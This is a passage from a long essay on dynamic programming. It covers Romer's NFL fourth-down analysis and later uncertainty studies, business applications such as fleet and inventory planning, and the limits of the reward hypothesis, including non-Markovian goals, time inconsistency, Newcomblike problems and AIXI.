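The same pattern held over the whole field. Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where the analysis favoured going for it, and went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where it favoured kicking.

### How far to trust the result

Romer valued each situation based on how teams actually played, then looked for better choices on fourth down. This amounts to one round of policy iteration. If coaches followed his advice, the values would change and he would have to recalculate them. He argued that the change would be small, because his advice altered less than one play per team in each first quarter.

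Romer also had a problem like the workshop's with its untried repair. Teams had gone for it on fourth down only 118 times in his sample, too few to estimate what would happen if they did it more often. He used 4,733 third-down plays instead, since teams on third down are also trying to gain the remaining yards. To test this substitute, he looked at 1,338 fourth-down attempts from entire games, excluding the last two minutes of each half. Their average result almost exactly matched the estimate from third downs. The test isn't perfect, because coaches chose when to make those attempts, but the result changed little when Romer allowed for the score and for how strongly bettors favoured each team. The idea of substituting third downs for fourth downs came from knowledge of football, not from the Bellman equation.

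Another objection is that teams want to win, not to score as many points as possible. Romer therefore estimated how much early points add to the chance of winning. He couldn't use actual winning margins, because teams change their tactics late in a close game. Instead, he built 26,718 artificial results by combining the first-half scores of pairs of games. In these, seven extra points raised the chance of winning by 16.2 percentage points and three raised it by 6.8. Seven points were worth 2.4 times as much as three, slightly more than the 2.33 times expected from the points alone, so a preference for safer points could not justify the kicks.

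Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points per game, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. He left open whether coaches were making a mistake or wanted something besides winning. Rust reports Romer's suggestion that coaches might mind a fall in their chance of winning during a game more than they welcome an equal rise. If fans feel the same way and their ticket purchases reflect it, kicking could be good for profits. The calculation identifies the choice that wins more games, but a coach or owner still has to decide whether winning is all that matters.

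### How coaching changed

Professional football was slow to respond to Romer's analysis. In 2006, over four years after it went online, an ESPN column used it as an example of how football people would rather resist a useful idea than rethink their old ones.

Coaches have since become much more likely to go for it on fourth down. Fox Sports counted 451 attempts in the 2014 season and 766 in 2024, an increase of 60 per cent per game. With a week of the 2025 season left, the total was already a record 837, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* reports that teams past midfield with one yard to go went for it 70 per cent of the time in 2014 and 88 per cent in 2024.

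The success rate also rose, from 46 to 57 per cent, which is weak evidence that coaches had been turning down good chances. The evidence is weak because losing teams go for it late in games out of desperation, and those attempts probably made up a larger share of the total when other attempts were rare.

It is also hard to say how much of the change is due to calculation. Rust describes how Doug Pederson, the coach of the Philadelphia Eagles, defended one fourth-down decision by saying it raised his team's chance of winning by 0.5 per cent. The Eagles won the Super Bowl that season, and other coaches may have been copying a champion as much as following the calculations. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that two other teams, the Cleveland Browns and New York Giants, were very aggressive on fourth down without much success. But if the benefit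 is about one win in three seasons, the record of one or two teams can't show whether the policy works.

### When the data run out

Analysts now usually estimate the chance of winning directly. They fit a machine-learning model to past plays, using facts such as the score, time left and field position to predict whether the team with the ball went on to win. For each of the three options on fourth down, they average the chances of winning over the positions it could lead to, then compare the averages. This is the comparison in Bellman's equation, but the value of each position is estimated from the final results of past games instead of being calculated from the values of later positions. Analysts such as Ben Baldwin publish the recommendations, often during the game.

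Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, asked how much confidence these recommendations deserve. Their model used 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but all the plays in a game share one result, and the data covered only 4,101 games with a winner. From an earlier simulation study, they concluded that the plays gave about as much information as half as many independent plays would.

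They measured the uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. They created 101 alternative versions of the football record by drawing games at random from the real one, so that some games appeared several times and others not at all. They then redrew the stretches of play within each game. They fitted the whole model again to each version and counted how often it recommended the same decision. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83 per cent of the models agreed, and uncertain if fewer than 67 per cent did.

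By this standard, Brill and colleagues were confident about only 48 per cent of the fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022 and uncertain about 27 per cent. The New England Patriots faced one of the uncertain decisions in a 2023 game, when they were four points behind and 17 yards from the goal line, needing three yards for a first down. In Baldwin's model, going for it had an advantage of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal, which counted as a strong recommendation. In Brill and colleagues' model, the advantage was 1.1 points, and the field goal came out ahead in 44 per cent of the refitted models.

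Romer's main finding held up. Where Brill and colleagues were confident that a team should kick, coaches kicked 91 per cent of the time, but where they were confident that a team should go for it, coaches did so only 49 per cent of the time. Brill and colleagues advise against criticising a coach for ignoring an uncertain recommendation, however large its estimated advantage.

They also say that their method understates the uncertainty because it ignores possible mistakes in the model. For example, public data record the distance to go in whole yards, but *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) points out that a coach can see the difference between an inch and a yard. It cites work by Michael Lopez, who concluded that coaches are too cautious, though earlier studies may have exaggerated how much. In October 2026, the Detroit Lions went for it on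 their own 24-yard line with the score level and failed. The official distance was one yard, but tracking data put it closer to two, and the league's Next Gen Stats model rated the decision a toss-up, according to Sports Illustrated's *Dan Campbell’s Puzzling Fourth-Down Calls Nearly Cost Lions in Win Over Packers*. The coach, Dan Campbell, said he had believed his team would make it.

A faster computer would not have settled that decision. Data from more games would help with some of the others, but the NFL plays fewer than 300 a season and the sport keeps changing. NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low* reports that new kickoff rules have improved teams' starting positions and that kickers now succeed from longer distances. Both changes affect the value of each option, so data from old games becomes less reliable for new ones. In the uncertain cases, the coach's opinion of fact may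 be as good as the model's estimate.

### Why so few firms use it

Firms face many decisions that look suitable for dynamic programming, and they have a strong incentive to make them well. Yet Rust could confirm only a handful of uses outside engineering. The chief risk officer of BlackRock, the investment company, knew of none in his part of the firm. Rust hadn't done a systematic survey, and Amazon's chief economist said he couldn't discuss the company's methods, so there may be more uses than Rust found.

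Rust considers three possible reasons why dynamic programming is not used more. People and firms may already choose almost perfectly through experience and not need it. They may choose badly but not know about the method, or be unable to formulate their problem in its terms. Or realistic problems may be too large for anyone to solve, since the computation some of them need grows exponentially with the number of variables. He rejects the first reason. In one experiment he cites, people struggled with a 25-period saving problem that involved no uncertainty, and tended to save too little. Of the other two, he gives more weight to the difficulty of formulating the problem.

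A good description of a problem can make the computation manageable. Rust and George Hall studied a steel wholesaler that bought about 9,000 products in bulk and sold them in smaller quantities. The best decision for each product depends mainly on the amount in stock and the current wholesale price. Treating all the products as one problem would involve 18,000 variables. If each could take ten values, the number of states would be a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. Treating the products separately gives 100 states for each, or 900,000 in all, which a computer can handle easily.

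The products can be treated separately only if buying more of one never limits what the company can buy of another. That requires enough warehouse space and money for all of them, and Hall and Rust judged that this company had both. The solution for each product is a pair of stock thresholds. When stock falls below the lower one, the company should order enough to reach the upper one. Both thresholds are lower when steel is expensive. In simulations using prices available to the company between 1997 and 2004, this rule increased profits by 12 to 29 per cent, depending on the product. But the company never adopted the rule, so nobody knows whether it would have done as well in practice.

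A Korean car rental company went further and ran an experiment. Its decision, much like the workshop's, was when to replace a car that was wearing out. The company replaced its cars after about 2.7 years. Sungjin Cho and Rust calculated that it should keep them roughly twice as long and charge less for the older ones, which would raise profits by 18 to 140 per cent depending on the car model. The managers worried that cheap old cars would draw customers away from new ones and damage the company's reputation. The company tested the idea at four rural branches, delaying replacement and taking 20 per cent off the price of cars over two years old. Few customers switched from newer cars, and average rental revenue was 12 per cent higher than at six comparison branches. The test supports keeping cars longer, but with only ten branches it can't confirm the size of the predicted gain. Even so, Rust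 lists the company among those that had not adopted dynamic programming in their operations.

The American railway Norfolk Southern adopted dynamic programming to plan the size of its locomotive fleet. It had over 2,000 locomotives, each costing well over $2 million to replace, and had used a simple statistical formula to estimate how many it needed. Warren Powell and colleagues spent several years building a simulation of the network, including breakdowns and time in the repair shop, and checked it against several years of records. They then used approximate dynamic programming to assign locomotives to trains. The railway used the system to shrink its fleet during the 2008 recession and to expand it again in 2010. Powell's team called the benefits very large but did not report the effect on profits.

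Even where firms use such systems, they tend to keep a person in charge. A hotel manager in another of Rust's examples usually followed the prices her software recommended, but overrode those that seemed unreasonable, such as very high prices for August, a slow month at her hotel.

Later evidence is broader but leads to much the same conclusion. Rawat covers uses of reinforcement learning in online recommendations, marketplaces, business operations and physical systems. He says the evidence from real deployments is narrower than the theory and simulations, and that success still depends on accurate simulators, as it did at Norfolk Southern.

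### What the successes have in common

In most of these cases, people agreed on the goal before anyone calculated anything. Checkers players want to win, and a railway wants enough locomotives without paying for spare ones. When the goal is incomplete, a correct calculation can lead to useless advice. In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, Rex Brown describes advising a vice-president of Stanley Tools to put the company's European headquarters in southern Germany, based on economic criteria the vice-president had specified. The vice-president chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children.

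The people doing the calculation also knew what each action would lead to, either from the rules or from good records. The same decision came up repeatedly. Repetition supplies the records and makes the average result the right thing to care about. A coach who faces hundreds of fourth downs can expect small advantages to add up, but someone who chooses a headquarters once gets only one result.

The case Rust calls the most successful he knows of fits this pattern poorly. An American company paid 87 salespeople a salary plus commission to sell contact lenses to eye doctors. Commission began only once a person's quarterly sales passed a quota, and stopped at a ceiling. The company also raised the quotas of people who sold a lot. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair found that sales tended to be low early in the quarter and jumped as people neared their quotas. Some salespeople also seemed to ease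 off after reaching them.

Misra and Nair wanted to predict how hard each salesperson would work under a different pay plan, but nobody had measured effort. They inferred it by assuming that each extra unit of effort produced one extra unit of sales, then used dynamic programming to model how each person would spread effort over time. The model recommended a different plan for each salesperson. The company feared that this would damage morale or seem discriminatory, neither of which the model's objective included, so in January 2009 it introduced one plan for everyone, without quotas or ceilings. Revenue rose by about 9 per cent, or $12 million a year.

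This is a before-and-after comparison, with no group that stayed on the old plan. Rust argues that the true gain was probably larger, because the new plan began during a deep recession. That is plausible, although people may not cut back much on contact lenses when money is short. If the gain is real, a model can be useful even when it rests on a rough guess about how people behave, provided that the existing rule is bad enough. The old quotas gave salespeople clear reasons to hold back, so the model didn't need to measure effort precisely to improve on them. But the managers decided, without putting a number on morale, that treating the staff alike was worth more than the extra profit from 87 separate plans.

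## Does every decision have the form that Bellman's equation needs?

The managers who put all 87 salespeople on one pay plan cared about how the plans compared with each other. A separate reward for each salesperson's plan can't capture this, because a plan can be unequal only in comparison with another. Bellman's equation needs a goal that can be split into one number per step, so that the numbers add up to the whole goal. The first premise of the reduction claim is that every goal can take this form. We can test this premise before asking which numbers are right.

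### The reward hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a version of this premise the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. He also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which went further by suggesting that intelligence itself, including perception and knowledge, serves to maximise reward. For example, to get as much food as possible, a squirrel has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them.

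The first argument for the hypothesis is its flexibility. Teaching slides from McGill University give the examples of an animal that minimises hunger, a Go player that maximises wins and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Any rule that assigns one action to each state can also be made the best policy by giving a reward of 1 whenever the decider follows it and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this makes the question of whether a reward can produce a given policy rather trivial.

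Such a reward doesn't support the claim that every decision can be reduced to optimisation, though, because whoever writes it must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the computer nothing to work out. The premise is useful only if people can state a goal before they know the best way to reach it.

### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals of this kind a reward can express. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them. A history lists everything the decider observes and does. For a reward to express the goal, the ranking has to meet five conditions, and the first four are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

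Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two gambles, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. The ranking of two prizes therefore can't depend on what else might have happened. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so bad that no odds could make the risk worth taking.

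These four conditions are enough to give each history a utility, and the reward for a step can then be the amount that the step adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, whereas the workshop's rewards depended only on the current state and action.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. Suppose the decider prefers one future, A, to another, B. Now put the same step, t, in front of both. The preference must keep its direction and become γ(t) times as strong, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can depend on the step but not on the futures. Writing u for utility,

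u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, this becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

The right-hand side is the sum of an immediate reward and the discounted value of the future. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if rewards and discount factors of this kind can reproduce it. The fifth condition therefore rules out any goal for which the past changes which future is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had obtained a similar formula in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) by assuming that preferences between futures do not depend on the past. They also showed that a sum without discounting needs a stronger assumption.

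Psychologists have found many ways that people's choices break the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. That reply is reasonable when someone makes a slip they would correct on reflection, but less convincing when the person thinks it over and still wants what the conditions rule out.

### Goals that link one step to another

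Suppose a parent buys a present for one child on Monday and for the other on Tuesday. Each present is either a book or a ball, and all the parent wants is for the two to match. Whatever rewards we assign to Monday's choice and to Tuesday's choice, the totals satisfy

(book, book) + (ball, ball) = (book, ball) + (ball, book),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If both matching pairs have the highest possible total, both mismatched pairs must have it too. No rewards make matching presents, and only matching presents, the best choice.

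Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used a mirror image of this example, in which the acceptable policies take different actions in two states. They also gave the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is only the current position. They then drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked for each set whether any reward could single it out. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and more failed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday goals, because random sets of policies may not resemble what people want.

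Skalse and Abate studied goals that combine several rewards. For example, an aid agency with one lorry can supply one of two villages each week, and wants the worse-supplied village to receive as much as possible. Over two weeks, then, sending both loads to the same village should score 0 and sending one to each should score 1. The parent's equation rules this out, since it would require 0 + 0 to equal 1 + 1. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can reproduce such a goal only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from some degenerate cases, this excludes helping the worst-off, counting how many targets are met, and reaching a minimum on one measure before maximising another.

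Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Whether the next gamble is worth taking may then depend on how much the decider already has. Skalse and Abate showed that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward based only on the current state and action can represent this preference for every possible history.

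The standard reply is to add the missing history to the state. If Tuesday's state records Monday's present, the parent can assign a reward to giving a matching one. The agency can record what each village has received, and the cautious gambler can keep a running total. The method is still developing: *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a running stock to the decision problem and can handle goals such as keeping a total within a range.

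A defender of the reduction claim can also reply that, with unlimited computation, only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate require that a reward rank all policies correctly because, in complex problems, an algorithm rarely finds the best one and has to choose well among the rest. With unlimited computation, then, a reward that favoured two books would satisfy the parent, even though it wrongly ranked two balls lower. But someone has to find an acceptable plan before writing that reward, and rewarding an agent for following a rule has the same problem.

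Adding history to the state takes little extra computation when one past fact is enough. If the whole past may matter, the state grows with every step, and so does the computation. The data also become less useful, because a state that contains the entire past never occurs twice. If rewards can depend on all of history, every consistent pattern of behaviour maximises some reward. The premise then has no counterexamples, but we can learn nothing from it about what people want.

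### Goals about what could happen

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A hiker who follows this instruction might never turn back, but she avoids climbing down to any ledge she couldn't climb back up from.

For any one known landscape, an ordinary reward can express this goal by penalising the places with no way back. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward can do so in every landscape. They consider using a different reward for each landscape unsatisfactory because somebody would need detailed knowledge of the terrain to list the dangerous places. That objection is fair for a robot that has to learn about its surroundings, but it is weaker against the reduction claim, which assumes that the facts are available and that a computer can draw up the list.

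Such a reward mixes values with facts, which is a problem for the claim. If a bridge collapses, the list of dangerous places changes even though the hiker still wants the same things. Abel and colleagues found the same problem with sets of acceptable policies, where each of several environments may have a reward that works even though no single reward works in all of them. Hanson's division of decisions into values and beliefs about facts is most useful when people can state their values once and keep them unchanged as the facts change. The hiker can do that in English, but not with a fixed reward for each place and action.

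### Limits and absolute priorities

Managers and regulators often set limits on risk. Suppose a factory manager wants the highest earnings she can get with at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident. Plan A earns 50 with no risk. Plan B earns 100 with a 2 per cent risk, so she chooses A. Now suppose a fair coin will decide whether the factory opens, and that a closed factory earns nothing and has no accidents. Plan A then averages 25 with no risk. Plan B averages 50 with a 1 per cent risk, which is within the limit, so she switches to B.

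The coin has reversed her ranking, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that goals with limits can break both independence and continuity. Her preference seems irrational here, because the coin does nothing to protect the workers on days when the factory opens. The manager could avoid the problem by putting a price on accidents, but she may have chosen a limit because she could not defend any price.

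Other people say that safety comes before everything else. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines the extreme case, an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This preference violates continuity, because no odds are good enough to compensate for the risk.

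Giving up continuity changes Bellman's equation surprisingly little. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences meeting the other three conditions correspond to a list of numbers compared in order, so that the second matters only when the first is tied. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to decisions made in sequence. Their rewards are lists, the discount factor becomes a table of numbers, and an equation much like Bellman's still holds. The best policies also keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, but they lose these properties when the goal includes a limit. Using several rewards also deals with the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of rewards can pick out any chosen group of policies that don't randomise.

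But a household that gave avoiding gas leaks absolute priority would spend its last pound to make a one-in-a-billion risk very slightly smaller. Hardly anyone lives like this, which suggests that most people who say safety comes first mean only that they give it a very large weight. If so, their preferences satisfy continuity.

Putting an enormous penalty into an ordinary reward causes another problem if the penalty has no limit. In many economic models, for example, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below* (Ma and Stachurski, 2019) explains that the usual proof then fails and the Bellman equation can have several solutions. The workshop's proof relied on each sweep reducing the largest error, D, but here there may be no largest error. Ma and Stachurski rewrite the equation in a form that restores a unique solution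 for many common models, though not for all.

### A plan that its author abandons

According to the principle of optimality, once the first part of the best plan is done, the rest of that plan is still the best way to continue. This principle can fail even in a problem with only one choice.

A planner scores every plan by its average payoff minus 0.1 times the variance of the payoff. Investors often use scores of this type. Variance is the average squared distance of the payoff from its average. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the planner receives 30. If it lands tails, she chooses between 4 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10.

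| | Take the 4 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the toss | 17 | 17.5 |
| Variance before the toss | 169 | 168.75 |
| **Score before the toss** | **0.1** | **0.625** |
| Average after tails | 4 | 5 |
| Variance after tails | 0 | 25 |
| **Score after tails** | **4** | **2.5** |

Before the toss she plans to gamble, but after tails she prefers the 4. At the start, most of the variance comes from the gap between the 30 on heads and whatever she gets on tails. The gamble raises the tails average from 4 to 5, and narrowing the gap this way reduces the variance by slightly more than the gamble's own risk adds. Once the coin has landed on tails, she can no longer get the 30, so the only variance left is from the gamble itself.

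Dynamic programming starts with the last choice, so it picks the 4 and returns a plan that scores 0.1, although a plan scoring 0.625 is available. Adding history to the state doesn't help, because the state already records that the coin landed on tails. Bowling and colleagues recommend adding to the state in a related case, where the best policy has to offset an earlier random reward. The planner here violates a different condition, independence, because she prefers the 4 to the gamble but reverses that preference when each comes with an even chance of 30.

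An ordinary utility can reproduce her original plan. If she values a final payoff x at 45x − x², then after tails the gamble is worth 175 on average and the 4 is worth 164, so she gambles. But the 45 is 10 plus twice 17.5, the average payoff of the plan she is trying to find. A computer could search for the right number. If the prize for heads changed, though, that number would usually change too, which would change the value she put on receiving 4.

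One could instead deny that her preferences are rational. Before the toss she would pay up to 0.525 for a contract that forced her to gamble, and after tails she would pay up to 1.5 to get out of it. Someone could collect both fees and leave her with the 4 she could have had without paying either. This is a good reason to distrust the scoring rule, but accepting it implies that many investors should change what they want.

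The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He studied people whose impatience changes as a date approaches, so that they abandon sensible plans without having learned anything new. He wrote that they can either bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. The planner gets 0.625 by the first method and 0.1 by the second.

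A computer can work out both answers instantly, because there are only two plans to compare. Optimisation still works here even though Bellman's equation doesn't. But neither the calculation nor any further fact about the coin can show whether to follow the plan the planner prefers before the toss or the one the planner prefers after tails.

### Combining different discount factors

Strotz found that a constant discount factor for each step of delay keeps a person's plans consistent. Two constant discount factors together can still produce a conflict. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.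 Adding the two totals gives these scores:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the same table applies tomorrow, so the best plan will again be to play that day and work afterwards. Someone who recalculates every day therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

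The same arithmetic applies to a household robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other. Pitis proved that no rule for combining such preferences can meet all of the following reasonable conditions. The individual and combined preferences must satisfy the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and tomorrow's actions must be ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the combined ranking must also place them equal. The rule must work for any set of individuals and give each of them some influence.

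The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. But after one step, each person's part of the sum has shrunk by that person's own discount factor. The weights can stay fixed only if all the discount factors are equal.

Pitis avoids the result by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying the weight on play by 0.5 each day and the weight on work by 0.9. On the second day, working from then on scores 2.70, while playing for one more day and then working scores 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned. Tracking the weights adds only one number per objective to the state.

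The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, play has less than a third of one per cent of its original weight relative to work. Pitis objects that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes, and suggests letting the inherited weights gradually fade. In a variant where the person slowly comes to value occasional play, a slow fade kept 3.198 of the 3.200 available by the first day's standards and still allowed habits to change later. How fast the weights should fade depends on how much say earlier deciders ought to have over later ones, which is a matter of opinion about value.

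### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness is the condition that philosophers have disputed most. The mathematician Robert Aumann dropped it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), calling it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He showed that utilities can still be assigned so that if someone prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility. But we can no longer infer from A's higher expected utility that the person prefers A, because they may not rank the two at all.

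Having no ranking differs from being indifferent, and the philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a student thinks neither law nor music would be the better career for her. If she considered them equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make her prefer law. If it doesn't, she didn't consider them equal. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that such options may still be comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". On either view, the student's preferences don't fit on a single scale. If law and music had the same number, law with the higher salary would have a higher number than music, yet she doesn't prefer it.

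The usual argument that such preferences are irrational involves a series of trades. The student holds an offer in law with the rise. She has no preference between that and music, so she agrees to swap. Then she agrees to swap music for law without the rise, and ends up with something plainly worse than she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. She has to remember those options, so the state must include her history. Adding history to the state makes the reward hypothesis hold in other cases, but here it protects her from a loss even though her preferences violate one of the hypothesis's conditions.

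Another reply is that the student lacks information and could rank the two lives if she knew more about them. That may well be true of careers. It seems less likely for justice and mercy, the example that Bowling and colleagues take from Chang, because a judge can know everything about a case and still be torn.

A computer can narrow the options without a complete ranking. It can use several utility functions, one for each way of weighing the options that the student finds reasonable, and discard any policy that another policy beats on all of them. One could then pick at random from the policies that remain, but Chang thinks that people can do better by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a reason to choose it that they didn't have before. If she is right, the student's own commitment settles the choice, rather than facts and calculation as the reduction claim requires.

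### When the result depends on the policy

What happens next sometimes depends on what other people expect the decider to do, as well as on the state and the action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In a trial that switches at random between days of careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and careful driving may look better. Once people know that these cars are always careful, they start cutting in front of them. The same careful action then leads to longer journeys because other drivers know the car's policy.

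The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both boxes. Someone who is good at predicting people has already put the million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Bell and colleagues use a version with smaller prizes, in which the predictor knows your policy but not what you will do on the day. Let p be the probability that you take only the closed box. The predictor puts 10 in it with probability p, and the open box always holds 5. Taking the closed box alone is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Whatever your policy is, taking both is worth 5 more. But the average result of the policy as a whole is

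p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. The best policy is always to take one box, and it earns 10. Bellman's equation would require that 10 to equal the value of the best available action, yet under this policy taking both boxes is worth 15.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a program learns the value of each action accurately and increasingly picks the best, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. Here that means taking both boxes and earning 5. In some problems such a program may never settle. In one old story, a man in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the man's policy, waits in the city where he expects the man to be. The man's best policy is to toss a fair coin. A program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't learn this policy, so the action it favours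 keeps changing.

The reply is to choose the whole policy at once. Maximising 5 + 5p is an easy optimisation problem, and so is the man's choice of odds. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the decider can't randomise unpredictably. Choosing whole policies gives up the convenience of comparing actions one state at a time, but unlimited computation would make up for that. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to be only partly like Newcomb's, since most of what happens around a car depends on how it moves and not on its reputation.

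Philosophers still disagree about what a rational person would do with the boxes. Some say to take both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together always contain more than the closed box alone. Others say to take only the closed box, because people with that policy leave with a million. The two sides can agree on every probability and the value of every prize, but they disagree about whether to optimise the action or the policy. A faster computer would not settle this, because each side would use it to solve a different problem.

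## Do the data fix the probabilities?

The second premise of the reduction claim is that data fix the probabilities. People who disagree about a decision often start with different priors, unlike the two sides in the dispute over Newcomb's boxes. If the premise is true, they should still end up with the same opinions about the facts once they have seen enough data.

### Two doctors and one treatment

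Suppose a clinic will adopt a new treatment if it works more than half the time, and two doctors are estimating its success rate. Statisticians often describe opinions about a rate with a Beta distribution, which can be read as a number of imaginary past successes and failures. An open-minded doctor has a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely and counts as one success and one failure. A sceptical doctor, who has seen similar treatments disappoint, has a Beta(2,8) prior, or two successes and eight failures. Each doctor adds these imaginary results to the real ones, then estimates the success rate by dividing total successes by total trials.

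| Real successes | Open-minded doctor | Sceptical doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 12 in 16 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 300 in 400 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

After four patients, the doctors disagree about whether to adopt the treatment. After sixteen, they both favour it, although their estimates still differ considerably. After 400, their estimates are almost the same. Statisticians describe this as the data washing out the prior.

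How many patients it takes for the doctors to agree depends on how firmly they hold their opinions and on what they have to decide. A doctor with a Beta(200,800) prior would still put the success rate at 0.36 after 300 successes in 400 patients. If side effects led the clinic to require a success rate of 0.74, the first two doctors would still disagree after 400 patients, because their estimates to three decimal places are 0.749 and 0.737.

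Long-run agreement also has conditions. A doctor who is certain that the rate is below one half will never give an estimate above one half, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Both doctors must also use a model that can describe what is happening. If the first patients were unusually healthy and neither doctor allows for that, the doctors may converge on the same wrong number.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version of this result in 1962. Roughly, if someone's prior gives some probability to everything that could really happen, their predictions eventually merge with the true probabilities. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that this holds even when the future differs from the past, as long as the truth is among the hypotheses. The natural next step is to include every hypothesis a computer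 could express.

### A prior over every program

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins by assuming unlimited computation. Hutter notes that perfect chess would then be trivial but driving a car would not, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely. Bellman's equation needs transition probabilities, and a driver in an unfamiliar world doesn't have them. Hutter replaces the unknown probabilities with Solomonoff's universal prior, extended to worlds that respond to an agent's actions, and uses the complete history as the state. He calls the resulting agent AIXI.

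*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives its choice of action at step k in a single line:

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ … max over aₘ of Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents a possible world. It takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q). The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far and then produce the particular future being considered. The bracket is the total reward from now until the final step, m. The alternating sums and maxima are dynamic programming, working back from the final step to the present.

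Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. In both programs, AIXI receives a reward of 1 at every step until it pulls a lever. Pulling the lever permanently changes the reward to 0 per step in the shorter program and 10 in the longer one. The average reward after pulling is 10/9, or about 1.11, per step, which is more than 1, so AIXI pulls the lever.

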